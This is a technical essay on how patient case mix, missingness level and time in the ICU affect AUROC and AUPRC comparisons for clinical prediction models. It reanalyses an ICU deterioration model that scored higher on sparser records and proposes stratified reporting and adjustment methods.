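Mixing patient groups had a large effect on a model for reading chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

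| Test images | Trained at the same hospital only | Trained at both hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Both together | – | 0.931 |

Training on images from both hospitals made almost no difference to the AUROC within either one. The pooled AUROC of 0.931 is higher than both within-hospital figures because about three quarters of the pairs, by the counts for the full dataset, contain one image from each hospital, and the network must have ordered roughly 98% of those pairs correctly. It could have done so by recognising the hospital, since a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of each hospital's images.

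They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied the two hospitals' rates while keeping the overall rate at 5%, so the overall rate could not explain any change in the score. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network scored higher on new images from the two hospitals than when the rates were equal. It did not score higher on images from a third source, in Indiana.

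The network trained on both hospitals may still have learned more about pneumonia than the others. On the Indiana images it had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai network and 0.725 for the NIH one. But only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for that AUROC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### Spread of risk within one group

Computing the AUROC within each stratum excludes pairs of patients from different strata. Each stratum's AUROC still depends on how much its patients differ from one another.

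Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and the log-odds of its predicted risk p, L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), is normally distributed across patients with mean μ and standard deviation s. Suppose also that events are rare, so that p is approximately e^L for nearly everyone.

Patients without the event then make up almost the whole group, so their log-odds approximately follow the group's distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation s.

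A patient with log-odds L has the event with probability of about e^L. Among patients with the event, the density of L is therefore proportional to

exp(−(L − μ)² ÷ 2s²) × exp(L)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times

exp(−(L − μ − s²)² ÷ 2s²)

This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation s, but its mean is μ + s², so patients with the event have log-odds s² higher on average.

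Now draw one patient with the event and one without. The difference between their log-odds is normal with mean s² and standard deviation s√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC ≈ Φ(s² ÷ (s√2)) = Φ(s ÷ √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In a group whose median risk is 2%, the formula gives:

| s | Range of risk for the middle 95% of patients | AUROC |
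| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8% to 5% | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.3% to 13% | 0.760 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% to 28% | 0.856 |

The model gives every patient the right risk in all three rows, and nobody could improve its ranking without new information about the patients. Its AUROC is lower in the first row only because the patients there are more alike.

*Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse to estimate the spread of risk from published AUROCs. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to s = 1.19 and one of 0.85 to s = 1.47. A spread only 23% wider can therefore raise the AUROC from 0.80 in one group to 0.85 in another, even if the model works equally well in both.

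### How accurate the formula is

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the same formula for any event rate, not only for rare events. They assume that the log-odds are normally distributed both among patients with the event and among those without it, with the same standard deviation in each group.

Austin and Steyerberg also simulated 1,600 scenarios under the more realistic assumption that a single predictor was normally distributed across all patients combined. The formula was very accurate up to an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.90. Above that it was less reliable, and its errors grew as the predictor's distribution within the two outcome groups became more skewed. In 9,298 Ontario patients with a heart attack, a model with 33 inputs predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.853, and the formula gave 0.855. For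 age alone, the formula gave 0.790, but the actual AUROC was 0.759. They think the formula was more accurate for the full model because adding up many inputs brings the log-odds closer to a normal distribution.

The formula gives too high an AUROC when events are common and risks vary widely. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated patients with an event rate of 50% and s = 3. The formula gives 0.98, but the AUROC was 0.92. When they made the patients more alike, with s = 2.25, the AUROC fell to 0.88, while the formula gives 0.94. The formula was therefore too high both times, but it gave approximately the right decrease.

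The formula also assumes calibration, so in real data it gives the AUROC that a model would have if its predictions were right. Nieboer and colleagues developed a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and the reaction of the pupils, and tested it in 14 other datasets. Five of the 15 datasets illustrate the possibilities:

| Dataset | s | AUROC from the formula | Actual AUROC |
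| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development data | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| TCDB | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| HIT II | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| APOE | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The spread of risk accounts for the low AUROC in SLIN and the high one in TCDB. The patients in HIT II varied more than those in the development data, yet the AUROC was lower, so the model's predictions must have fitted those patients badly. In APOE, the three inputs separated survivors from non-survivors much better than the model predicted. Nieboer and colleagues found that incorrect coefficients had a substantial influence in eight of the 14 datasets. Case mix is therefore one explanation to check when an AUROC changes, but often not the only one.

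Greater variation among patients can also offset a weaker predictor effect. In another of their simulations, the new group had both, and the AUROC stayed at 0.92. It would have been 0.96 if the model's coefficients had been right for that group.

### Why a higher event rate raises the AUPRC but not the AUROC

The mean μ does not appear in Φ(s ÷ √2). If an epidemic doubled every patient's odds of the event, μ would rise by 0.69 and the event rate would nearly double, but s would not change and the AUROC would stay about the same.

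Including more patients with the event, without changing what they are like, also raises the event rate. This leaves the AUROC the same, as in the earlier example with ten copies of each patient without the event.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that this second kind of change is typical of diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses. A specialist clinic sees more patients with the disease, but the disease looks much the same there. In prognosis, the patient's characteristics lead to the outcome, and hospitals usually differ in their mix of those characteristics. A well-calibrated model can then stay calibrated while its AUROC changes.

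A simulation in the same paper has three prognostic settings in which risk depends on patient characteristics in the same way. The listed parameters give an event rate of 9% in the first setting and 33% in the other two. A perfectly calibrated model would have AUROCs of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61, respectively. The AUROC is highest where events are rarest, and it is lower in the third setting than in the second because patients' risks vary less there.

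Van Amsterdam also compared the AUROCs of 342 heart disease models with those from 1,170 later validations. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations tested diagnostic models, and many real models mix causes and symptoms.

The AUPRC does rise with the event rate, as the same example showed, because precision depends on how many patients without the event the model could falsely flag. If a model flags 50% of patients with the event and 10% of those without it, its precision is 9% at an event rate of 2% and 56% at an event rate of 20%.

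McDermott and colleagues tested their warning about choosing models by AUPRC on two simulated groups with event rates of 5% and 1%. They repeatedly made small random changes to a model's scores, keeping the best version each time. When they chose by AUROC, the ranking improved in both groups. When they chose by AUPRC, it improved in the 5% group but worsened in the 1% group.

### Comparing the AUROCs of two strata

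A stratum's AUROC compares only the patients within that stratum, so the model's task differs between strata. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, demonstrate this with simulated data, in which they could give the model the correct ranking. The model's overall AUROC was 0.81. They then split the test set in half with an algorithm that looks for patients among whom a model ranks well or badly. The AUROC was 0.69 in one half and 0.88 in the other.

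The half with the lower AUROC consisted of patients with mid-range scores, among whom events and non-events overlap. The other half combined patients with very low and very high scores, who are easy to tell apart. The algorithm was designed to find such a division, so the difference in AUROC is larger than an ordinary split would produce, but no error in the model caused it.

Ren and colleagues applied the same method to PREVENT, a model used in American guidelines to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. In data from a national health survey, each half had 2,663 people. One half had 37 deaths from cardiovascular disease and an AUROC of 0.88. The other had 190 deaths and a lower AUROC, which the paper gives as 0.78 in one place and 0.73 in another. In a British cohort, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.76 and 0.71.

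Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine how far researchers can trust results split by subgroup. They consider an ideal model, which gives every patient the true probability of the event given the inputs and the subgroup, and several ways in which subgroups might differ, such as in their characteristics, how common the disease is, or how it presents. In each case, even the ideal model may perform better in some subgroups than in others, because the subgroups' risks are distributed differently.

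Their proofs cover measures that average one value per patient. The AUROC is not such a measure, but it followed the same pattern in their simulations. Comparing two groups' AUROCs therefore does not by itself provide evidence of whether a model fails one group or serves both equally well.

Pfohl and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a model is good because differences between the patients explain its uneven results. A model that ignores important inputs in every subgroup can perform unevenly for the same reason as an ideal one. Adjusting for the make-up of the groups would remove the difference without revealing that the model is poor in all of them. If the data do not represent the patients for whom the model is meant, both the raw and adjusted comparisons are valid only under assumptions about how the patients were selected.

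In strata defined by missingness level, the spread of the predicted risks (s in the formula) depends on the available data as well as on the patients. A calibrated model given only a patient's age and heart rate has to keep its predictions closer to the average than one also given the lactate and creatinine. If the patients are equally varied, sparser records should therefore lower the AUROC. If a model scores higher on sparse records, something else must outweigh the lost information, such as more varied patients, informative gaps or a mix of early and late hours within the stratum.

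The labels may also be less accurate for sparse records, because more of the ill patients with such records may have gone untested and been labeled healthy. The two AUROCs would then measure agreement with labels of different accuracy.

### When separating the groups is useful

There may be good reason to count pairs from different groups, because hospitals often need to compare such patients. Kallus and Zhou make this point about scores used to decide who gets limited help first. In data from the Framingham heart study, they found that a model of ten-year coronary risk had an AUROC of 0.768 both among men and among women. But these within-group AUROCs do not show how the model ranked men against women. A man who developed the disease ranked above a woman who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while a woman who developed it ranked above a man who did not in only 73.7%.

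Separating high-risk from low-risk groups can also save a lot of work. In the example of two groups of 1,000, suppose a hospital can review only half of the 2,000 patients. Reviewing 1,000 patients at random would reach about 110 of the 220 who will have the event, while reviewing the high-risk group would reach 200. This is useful if the staff don't already know which group is at higher risk. If the groups are an intensive care unit and a general ward, they do know, and could get the same result without a model.

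The value of the pairs between groups therefore depends on what the user already knows. Doctors know which of their own patients they have tested for lactate, so a model that ranks those patients by which tests are missing mostly repeats the doctors' own judgement. A night team covering several unfamiliar wards might learn something from the same ranking. If that team did not know the event rates of the two groups in the example, the relevant AUROC would be the pooled value of 0.73. For a nurse who works only in the high-risk group, it would be 0.5.

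## An intensive care model that scored higher on sparser records

Sadanandan's deterioration model, described in a March 2026 preprint, had an AUROC of 0.73 on the denser records in its test set and 0.82 on the sparser ones. If the patients in both groups were equally varied, the model should have ranked them less accurately with less data. The published counts are detailed enough to test some of the possible reasons for the difference.

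### The model and its results

Sadanandan used 74,822 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV and made about 5.7 million hourly predictions. The model predicts whether the patient will die, start a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) or start mechanical ventilation within the next 24 hours. A recurrent network processes the 48-hour grid of 26 vital signs and laboratory values, and a language model trained on clinical text processes the latest radiology report.

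Empty cells enter the network as zero, which is the variable's average after rescaling, and a mask marks the cells that hold a value. The mask gives the network direct access to the measurement pattern. The length of the blank stretch at the start of the window also indicates how long the patient has been in the ICU.

On the test set the full model reached an AUROC of 0.786. Without the radiology reports it reached 0.760, and with the reports alone 0.527, barely better than chance. Two simpler models, XGBoost and logistic regression, reached 0.749 and 0.717. Sadanandan then split the full model's predictions by missingness level:

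| Missingness level | AUROC | AUPRC | Events | Predictions | Event rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–80% | 0.7296 | 0.0894 | 10,337 | 527,689 | 2.0% |
| 80% or more | 0.8193 | 0.2667 | 12,936 | 295,952 | 4.4% |
| All | 0.7857 | 0.1908 | 23,273 | 823,641 | 2.8% |

An event here is a prediction that a death or treatment start followed within 24 hours, so one patient can supply many of them.

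Sadanandan attributes the higher scores on sparser records to confounding between missingness and acuity. Patients with few measurements tend to be sicker, or at a later stage of their stay when staff measure less, and their clinical signal is stronger. Sadanandan adds that the result does not mean the model benefits from missing data.

The event rates support part of this, since the sparse windows carry more than twice the risk. But a higher event rate cannot raise the AUROC by itself, and a "stronger signal" means almost the same thing as a higher AUROC. Something else must explain why the high-risk windows are easier to rank.

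Patients in high-risk groups are often harder to rank by risk. Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, used MIMIC-III to predict whether doctors would start a vasopressor or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat in the next 15 minutes. The event rate was higher in windows where the patient was already receiving antibiotics than in windows without them (0.25% versus 0.19%), but the AUROC was lower (0.779 versus 0.831). Most other treatments showed the same pattern, with the largest drops in AUROC for blood products, sedatives and painkillers. The researchers suggest that severe illness and complicated physiology hide the warning signs in the blood pressure.

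### Pairs within and between the two strata

Sadanandan's counts give the weight of each kind of pair in the pooled AUROC:

| Event from | Non-event from | Share of pairs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse stratum | Sparse stratum | 19.7% | 0.819 |
| Dense stratum | Dense stratum | 28.7% | 0.730 |
| Sparse stratum | Dense stratum | 35.9% | not reported |
| Dense stratum | Sparse stratum | 15.7% | not reported |

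A score based only on the stratum, with every sparse window ranked above every dense one, would order the pairs in the third row correctly, order those in the fourth row incorrectly and tie those in the first two. Its AUROC would be 0.359 + ½ × 0.484 = 0.601.

The pairs within strata have an average AUROC of (0.197 × 0.8193 + 0.287 × 0.7296) ÷ 0.484 = 0.766. The pairs between strata account for the rest of the pooled AUROC, so their average is (0.7857 − 0.484 × 0.766) ÷ 0.516 = 0.804.

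Mixing the two strata does little to inflate Sadanandan's overall result, since the pooled AUROC is only 0.020 above the average within strata. In the pneumonia study, by comparison, the pooled AUROC of 0.931 was more than 0.12 above that at either hospital.

The measurement pattern could still play a larger role, because the strata are wide. Two windows in the sparse stratum can differ by many hours in the ICU and by several hundred filled cells, and a model can use those differences to order pairs within a stratum too.

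### How varied the patients would have to be

Case mix could account for the whole difference between 0.73 and 0.82. Under the risk-spread formula, the log-odds of a calibrated model would need a standard deviation of 0.86 in the dense stratum and 1.29 in the sparse one. Combined with the event rates, these spreads imply the following risks:

| Stratum | Spread of log-odds | Median risk without an event | Middle 95% of risks without an event |
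| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.86 | 1.4% | 0.3% to 7% |
| Sparse | 1.29 | 1.9% | 0.2% to 20% |

So the safest patients would be about equally safe in both strata, but the sparse stratum would include many more patients who were plainly in danger. That is plausible for an ICU, but the calculation is not evidence for it, because the formula turns any AUROC above 0.5 into some spread.

If the model were calibrated with these spreads, the pooled AUROC would be 0.789. If it instead ignored the higher risk in sparse windows and gave non-events the same typical score in both strata, the pooled AUROC would be 0.786 with the same spreads. The reported value is 0.786, but the two predictions are too close to tell which case is right, so the published table cannot show whether the model raises its scores when a window is sparse.

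The two unreported AUROCs would help distinguish the two cases. For sparse events against dense non-events, the AUROC would be about 0.90 in the calibrated case and 0.86 in the other. For dense events against sparse non-events, it would be about 0.60 in the calibrated case and 0.68 in the other.

Calibration is also a weak point of the model itself. Sadanandan corrected the raw probabilities with a single scaling factor, fitted on the test set, which reduced the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) from 0.076 to 0.030. But forecasting 2.8% for every patient at every hour would achieve a better score of 0.0275. The correction left the ranking unchanged, so it does not affect the AUROCs. However, the spreads in the table describe a hypothetical calibrated model, and the real model's probabilities may look quite different.

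### The AUPRC

The AUPRC was three times as high in the sparse stratum, and Sadanandan attributes part of the difference to its higher event rate. The AUPRC expected by chance equals the event rate, and the model's AUPRC was 4.6 times that rate on dense windows and 6.1 times on sparse ones.

The event rate's contribution has a limit. At a given alarm threshold, let T be the share of events the model flags, F the share of non-events it flags, and π the event rate. Then

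precision = πT ÷ (πT + (1 − π)F)

Raising π from 2.0% to 4.4% without changing T or F multiplies precision by at most 2.23 when T ≥ F. If the dense stratum had the sparse stratum's event rate, its AUPRC could therefore rise from 0.089 to at most 0.20. The sparse stratum reached 0.267, so the model must also separate events from non-events better there. The AUROC also indicates better separation, but neither metric shows the reason for it.

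### Sparse windows are probably early windows

Sparse windows seem to come from earlier hours, when the look-back window is still filling, although Sadanandan suggests they may come from later ones. Up to hour 9, every window is at least 81% empty however much staff measure, so all predictions from those hours belong to the sparse stratum.

The real boundary is probably much later. Every test window was at least 55% empty, so none was more than 45% full. If the patients with the most measurements filled their windows at a steady rate from admission, they would pass 20% after about 21 hours (48 × 0.20 ÷ 0.45). Patients with fewer measurements would take longer. Some patients may pass 20% sooner, since staff often measure more on arrival.

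An inconsistency makes the timing harder to determine. The paper describes hourly predictions from hour 6 to hour 48, which allows at most 43 per stay, but it reports 5.7 million predictions from 74,822 stays, an average of about 76 per stay. Either the predictions continued past hour 48 in long stays, or something else in the description is wrong.

The sparse stratum holds 36% of all predictions, and a simple split between early and late hours would give about that share under either reading:

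| Predictions per stay | Assumed density | Last sparse hour | Expected sparse share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43 | 45%, the maximum the paper implies | 21 | 16 of 43, or 37% |
| 76 | 28%, the average before filling in *DRIFT* | 34 | 29 of 76, or 38% |

Both rows assume that every patient's grid fills at the same rate, and the match could be a coincidence. Still, time in the ICU alone could explain nearly all of the sparse stratum, even if staff watched all the patients equally closely.

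If predictions did run past hour 48, some sparse windows could come late in a stay, as Sadanandan suggests. The patient would have been present for the whole window, and staff would have recorded less than a fifth of the cells over two days. That might happen while a stable patient waits for a ward bed or when a dying patient receives only comfort care.

Patients could be easier to rank in the early hours because they differ more then. On the first day, an ICU can hold one patient who needs only a night of observation after surgery and another who is developing shock. Two days later, the first has usually left, and the second is on treatment or has died. Excluding stays under 24 hours, as the study did, reduces this contrast.

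Early hours are not always easier, however. In *DT-ICU*, Guo (2026) tested a model that predicted death in MIMIC-IV from different amounts of patient history. Its AUROC rose sharply between 4 and 12 hours and levelled off at about 0.97, while its AUPRC rose from 0.67 at 4 hours to about 0.84 at 48. These figures should be read with caution because they are unusually high, and the same model scored only 0.88 when it always received 72 hours of data. The outcome also differs importantly from Sadanandan's, because a patient can still die after starting treatment but cannot start the same treatment for the first time again.

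Data from Koebe and colleagues also provide direct evidence against the idea that staff measure sicker ICU patients less often. The two hours before a drug was started contained a median of three blood pressure readings, compared with two in other windows. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what Sadanandan's acuity explanation implies.

### Patients already on treatment

Sadanandan's outcome includes the start of a vasopressor or a ventilator. Patients already on one of these remain in the data as non-events, unless another qualifying event follows. They are often very ill, and their vital signs and laboratory results can resemble those of a patient about to start treatment. High scores for these patients reflect their illness but count as errors in the AUROC.

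The number of such patients grows during the stay. At hour 6, some patients who will need a vasopressor have not yet started one. By hour 40, most of them have, and their records have had time to fill. The dense stratum should therefore contain more treated non-events.

Blood pressure measurements may strengthen this link. Sadanandan's list of source measurements has separate entries for arterial-line and cuff pressures. If the model also kept them separate, three of its 26 variables could have values only for patients with an arterial line. Doctors commonly place one in patients on vasopressors, so treatment would make these patients' records denser.

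How many treated patients would it take to produce the whole difference? Suppose the model ranks untreated patients equally well in both strata, with an AUROC of 0.8193, but cannot tell treated non-events from real events, so that those pairs score 0.5. Suppose also that only the dense stratum has treated patients, and let q be their share of its non-events. Then

0.8193 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.7296

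which gives q = 0.28. That is not an outlandish figure. Doctors started one of the drugs studied by Koebe and colleagues in 30% of ICU stays, and those stays lasted a median of 3.3 days, compared with 1.8 for the rest. Longer stays supply more hourly predictions, and Sadanandan's outcome covers ventilators as well. On the other hand, some treated patients must also be in the sparse stratum, and the model may recognise others as stable, so treatment probably explains only part of the gap.

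Other researchers leave treated patients out. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, predicted new vasopressor use only when the patient was not on a vasopressor, and new ventilation only when not on a ventilator. A study of language models, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), compared patients before their first continuous vasopressor with patients who never received one during the stay. This also keeps treated patients from being counted as non-events, but the comparison group depends on what happened later, which a hospital could not know when making the prediction.

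### Different events in the two strata

The two strata may also contain different kinds of event. Because every stay lasted at least 24 hours, no ICU deaths occurred before hour 24. A prediction at hour 6 covers the period up to hour 30, so only the last six hours of that period can include an ICU death. Nearly all events in the earliest windows must therefore be treatment starts, while later windows can include many more deaths.

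Treatment starts may be easier to predict. Doctors give vasopressors largely because blood pressure is low, and blood pressure is one of the model's inputs. In the study by Koebe and colleagues, the latest reading alone predicted drug starts with an AUROC of 0.686, although over a horizon of 15 minutes rather than 24 hours. Sadanandan acknowledges that the combined outcome mixes different conditions and proposes a separate model for each, but reports no results by type of event.

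Events may also be closer to the time of prediction when the window is sparse. If a patient goes on a ventilator at hour 12, the positive predictions run from hour 6 to hour 11 and are on average three and a half hours ahead of the event. If the patient goes on at hour 46, they run from hour 22 to hour 45 and are on average twelve and a half hours ahead. If hour 21 divides sparse windows from dense ones, the first patient's positive predictions all come from sparse windows and the second patient's all come from dense ones.

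Events are usually easier to predict at shorter lead times. In *Actionwave* (2026), a benchmark on surgical patients, the average AUROC fell from 0.643 at five minutes ahead to 0.561 at 75 minutes, although the set of eligible patients also changed. But lead time could also put the sparse stratum at a disadvantage. If treatment starts at hour 30, the sparse predictions are made 9 to 24 hours ahead and the dense ones 1 to 8 hours ahead. The net effect depends on when the events occurred, which the intensive care paper does not report.

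Inaccurate labels are less likely to explain the higher score here than in studies of sepsis or kidney injury. Hospitals record deaths, vasopressors and ventilators whether or not anyone ordered a laboratory test, so a sparse record is unlikely to be missing many events.

### Chance

Sadanandan gives no confidence intervals. Successive hours from one patient are nearly the same observation, so the predictions are far from independent. Each death or treatment start can make up to 24 predictions positive, so the 23,273 positive predictions may come from as few as about 970 separate events.

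Even with so few events, chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.090. A standard approximation that treats each event as a single observation and the two strata as independent gives a margin of error of about ±0.035. Resampling whole patients would give a proper interval, which might be wider because one patient can have several events, but it would have to be more than twice as wide to include zero.

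### Analyses that would decide

The table shows a real difference in how well the model ranks the two sets of windows, but it isn't evidence for or against the idea that missing measurements improve predictions. The stratum label alone gives an AUROC of 0.601, but Sadanandan reports no value-free baseline within either stratum. On the PhysioNet sepsis data, the hour of the stay alone reached 0.728, so a baseline that also used the hour could score well above 0.601 here.

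The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Analysis | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in the ICU | Compare sparse and dense windows at the same hour | The difference mostly disappears |
| Treated non-events | Drop each treatment's predictions once it has begun | The dense stratum's AUROC rises towards 0.82 |
| Type of event | Score deaths, vasopressors and ventilation separately | The strata differ much less for each outcome |
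| Warning time | Score events at equal distances from the prediction | The difference shrinks |
| Measurement pattern | Score a value-free baseline in each stratum | It comes close to the full model on sparse windows |

The comparison at equal hours should come first because several of the other explanations also depend on time. If dense windows still have a lower AUROC than sparse ones at hour 30, time into the stay cannot fully explain the difference. If the difference disappears, time into the stay accounts for it, but the other analyses are still needed to find out what changes as the stay goes on.

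It is practical to score a model separately at each hour. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) does this for predictions of in-hospital death from the first 1 to 12 hours of ICU records in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with uncertainty intervals calculated by resampling the patients 2,000 times. All the patients were alive and in hospital at 24 hours, so early deaths do not change the group from one hour to the next.

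Sadanandan's data are available to other researchers. Most of these analyses need only the existing predictions with the hour, treatment status and event time attached, but the value-free baseline would require training a new model.

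## How to separate skill from case mix

A model has *skill* if it ranks patients better than is possible from case mix, time in hospital and the measurement pattern alone. No single statistic measures skill, because these influences overlap. Researchers can estimate it better by reporting full results for each stratum and then holding one influence constant at a time.

### Reporting by missingness level

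Researchers should set the boundaries between strata using only the training data, before they score the model. Otherwise they can keep moving the boundaries until two strata look different, which is what Ren and colleagues designed their algorithm to do.

Researchers should calculate the missingness level before imputing any missing values, using only the cells between admission and the time of prediction. Vital signs and laboratory tests need separate strata. In the PhysioNet 2019 data, 26 of the 34 measured variables are laboratory tests, so a patient with every vital sign charted hourly and no laboratory tests would have a combined missingness of 76%. Dividing the records into thirds by missingness separately at each hour of the stay also gives every stratum the same mix of early and late predictions.

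A blank table for the results could look like this:

| Stratum | Patients | Patients with event | Predictions | Event rate | AUROC (95% interval) | Value-free AUROC (95% interval) | Observed ÷ predicted events | Calibration slope | Spread of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vital signs: densest third | | | | | | | | | |
| Vital signs: middle third | | | | | | | | | |
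| Vital signs: sparsest third | | | | | | | | | |
| Laboratory tests: densest third | | | | | | | | | |
| Laboratory tests: middle third | | | | | | | | | |
| Laboratory tests: sparsest third | | | | | | | | | |
| All predictions | | | | | | | | | |

The event rate is the share of predictions followed by an event. Observed ÷ predicted events is 1 if the average predicted risk is right. The *calibration slope* comes from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. Patients can move between strata during a stay, so the patient counts may add up to more than the total.

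The intervals should come from resampling whole patients. The researcher draws patients at random with replacement, keeps all of each patient's predictions, and recalculates the AUROCs, repeating the whole process perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two strata, the researcher subtracts one AUROC from the other within each resample, because the same patient may have contributed to both strata.

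A model's measured performance can differ widely between small strata by chance. In *stratum-eval*, Farooq tested a sepsis model on 35 ICU stays and found an AUROC of 0.829 for men (interval 0.569 to 1.000) and 0.961 for women (0.833 to 1.000). Each group had only seven stays with sepsis.

### A value-free baseline in every stratum

The 2026 preprint on test ordering in MIMIC-IV reports a value-free baseline within strata based on chronic disease. These are its AUROCs for death in hospital:

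| Chronic disease score | Admissions | Deaths | Ordering patterns | Values | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 38,627 | 879 | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| 1–3 | 3,322 | 70 | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| 4 or more | 3,856 | 139 | 0.851 | 0.889 | 0.886 |

The combined model's AUROC is 0.053 lower in the last row than in the first. The ordering model, which uses no results, drops by 0.061, so chronically ill patients are probably harder to rank by any method. The combined model's drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it handles their results badly.

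A weak baseline makes the full model look more skilful than it is. When the researchers replaced their summary counts with the raw sequence of counts and used a recurrent network, the baseline's score for predicting death rose from 0.906 to 0.912, though its score for readmission fell slightly. The baseline should also suit the stratum. Performance declined significantly when Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues applied their hospital-wide model of doctors' actions to heart attack patients, so a baseline trained on all patients may be too weak within one group.

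Some tests help define the outcome, but removing them from the baseline may not show how much they contribute to its performance. In the ordering preprint, deleting the creatinine counts from the kidney injury baseline lowered the AUROC by only 0.0015. This is weak evidence that creatinine ordering contributes little, because the other tests in the same panel still indicate that creatinine was ordered. Deleting the antibiotic and other antimicrobial inputs from the sepsis baseline lowered its AUROC from 0.913 to 0.897.

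### Comparing patients at the same hour

To remove the effect of time in hospital, the researcher can compare only predictions made at the same hour of the stay. Let A_t be the AUROC among predictions made at hour t, and P_t the number of those predictions that an event followed. Then

hour-matched AUROC = Σ_t P_t × A_t ÷ Σ_t P_t

By this measure, Hendel's clock-only sepsis model would fall from 0.728 to exactly 0.5.

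A related method, *onset matching*, gives each patient without sepsis an artificial onset time. The researcher pairs the patient at random with a septic patient whose onset came no later than the end of the first patient's stay, and then ignores everything after that hour. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured how much this changes the AUROC. They trained neural networks on MIMIC-IV and tested them on held-out MIMIC-IV patients and on 40,132 ICU stays in Berlin, scoring the same predictions in three ways:

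| Evaluation | Predictions scored | Change with matching, MIMIC-IV | Change with matching, Berlin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | Every hour, positive if sepsis begins within 6 hours | −0.06 | Little change |
| Fixed horizon | One per patient, 6 hours before onset | −0.14 | Little change |
| Peak score | The highest one per patient before onset | +0.04 | +0.08 |

Without matching, the record of a patient who does not have sepsis usually ends at discharge, when the patient is stable and easy to recognise as low-risk. Matching removes many of these easy hours, which probably explains the lower AUROCs in MIMIC-IV. It also shortens the records of patients without sepsis, so their highest scores fall and the peak-score AUROC rises.

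The choice of evaluation affected the AUROC even before matching. In Berlin, it was 0.67 with continuous evaluation and 0.61 with a fixed horizon. Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation without matching because a real warning system also runs during the hours before discharge. That is reasonable for estimating how the system would perform on a ward, but including those easy hours can hide a lack of skill. Researchers who claim that a model has skill should therefore report the matched figure as well.

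They also scored the models at horizons of up to 100 hours to check whether the models predict sepsis or only general ill health. At long horizons, the AUROC fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed high in MIMIC-IV, which may mean that the models had learned patterns specific to the MIMIC-IV hospital.

Matching patients by time in the ICU creates its own selection problem, because a comparison at hour 40 excludes those who recovered or died earlier. Matching also doesn't remove differences in how often patients are tested, since a worried doctor can order more tests at any hour.

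### Adjusting the AUROC for a covariate

*Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) describes a more general version of the hour-matched AUROC. A *covariate* is any other characteristic that might affect the scores, such as age, hospital, hour or missingness level. The method compares each patient with the event only with event-free patients who have the same covariate value. If the patient scores above 80% of them, the patient's percentile is 0.8. The adjusted AUROC is the average percentile of all patients with the event.

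For strata, this works out as

adjusted AUROC = Σ_g (P_g ÷ P) × A_gg

where P_g ÷ P is stratum g's share of the events and A_gg is the AUROC within it. In the earlier example of a score that only separated a high-risk group from a low-risk one, the pooled AUROC was 0.730 and the adjusted one is 0.5. For Sadanandan's two missingness strata it is 0.779, close to the pooled 0.786.

Janes and Pepe used the method to estimate how well prostate-specific antigen detects prostate cancer among men of the same age. Older men tend to have higher antigen levels and more cancer, so part of the test's apparent performance on an unadjusted curve comes from separating older men from younger ones.

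The adjusted AUROC is easiest to interpret when the model ranks patients equally well at every covariate value. Otherwise it is a weighted average that can hide the difference between strata the researcher wants to explain. *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis* (2009) distinguishes covariates that shift the scores of event-free patients, as differences between hospitals can, from those that change how well the test works, as the severity of disease often does. Missingness level may do both. Adjusting for missingness can also remove real skill when low blood pressure both helps the model correctly identify a patient as ill and leads the doctor to order more tests.

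### Shuffling values between patients

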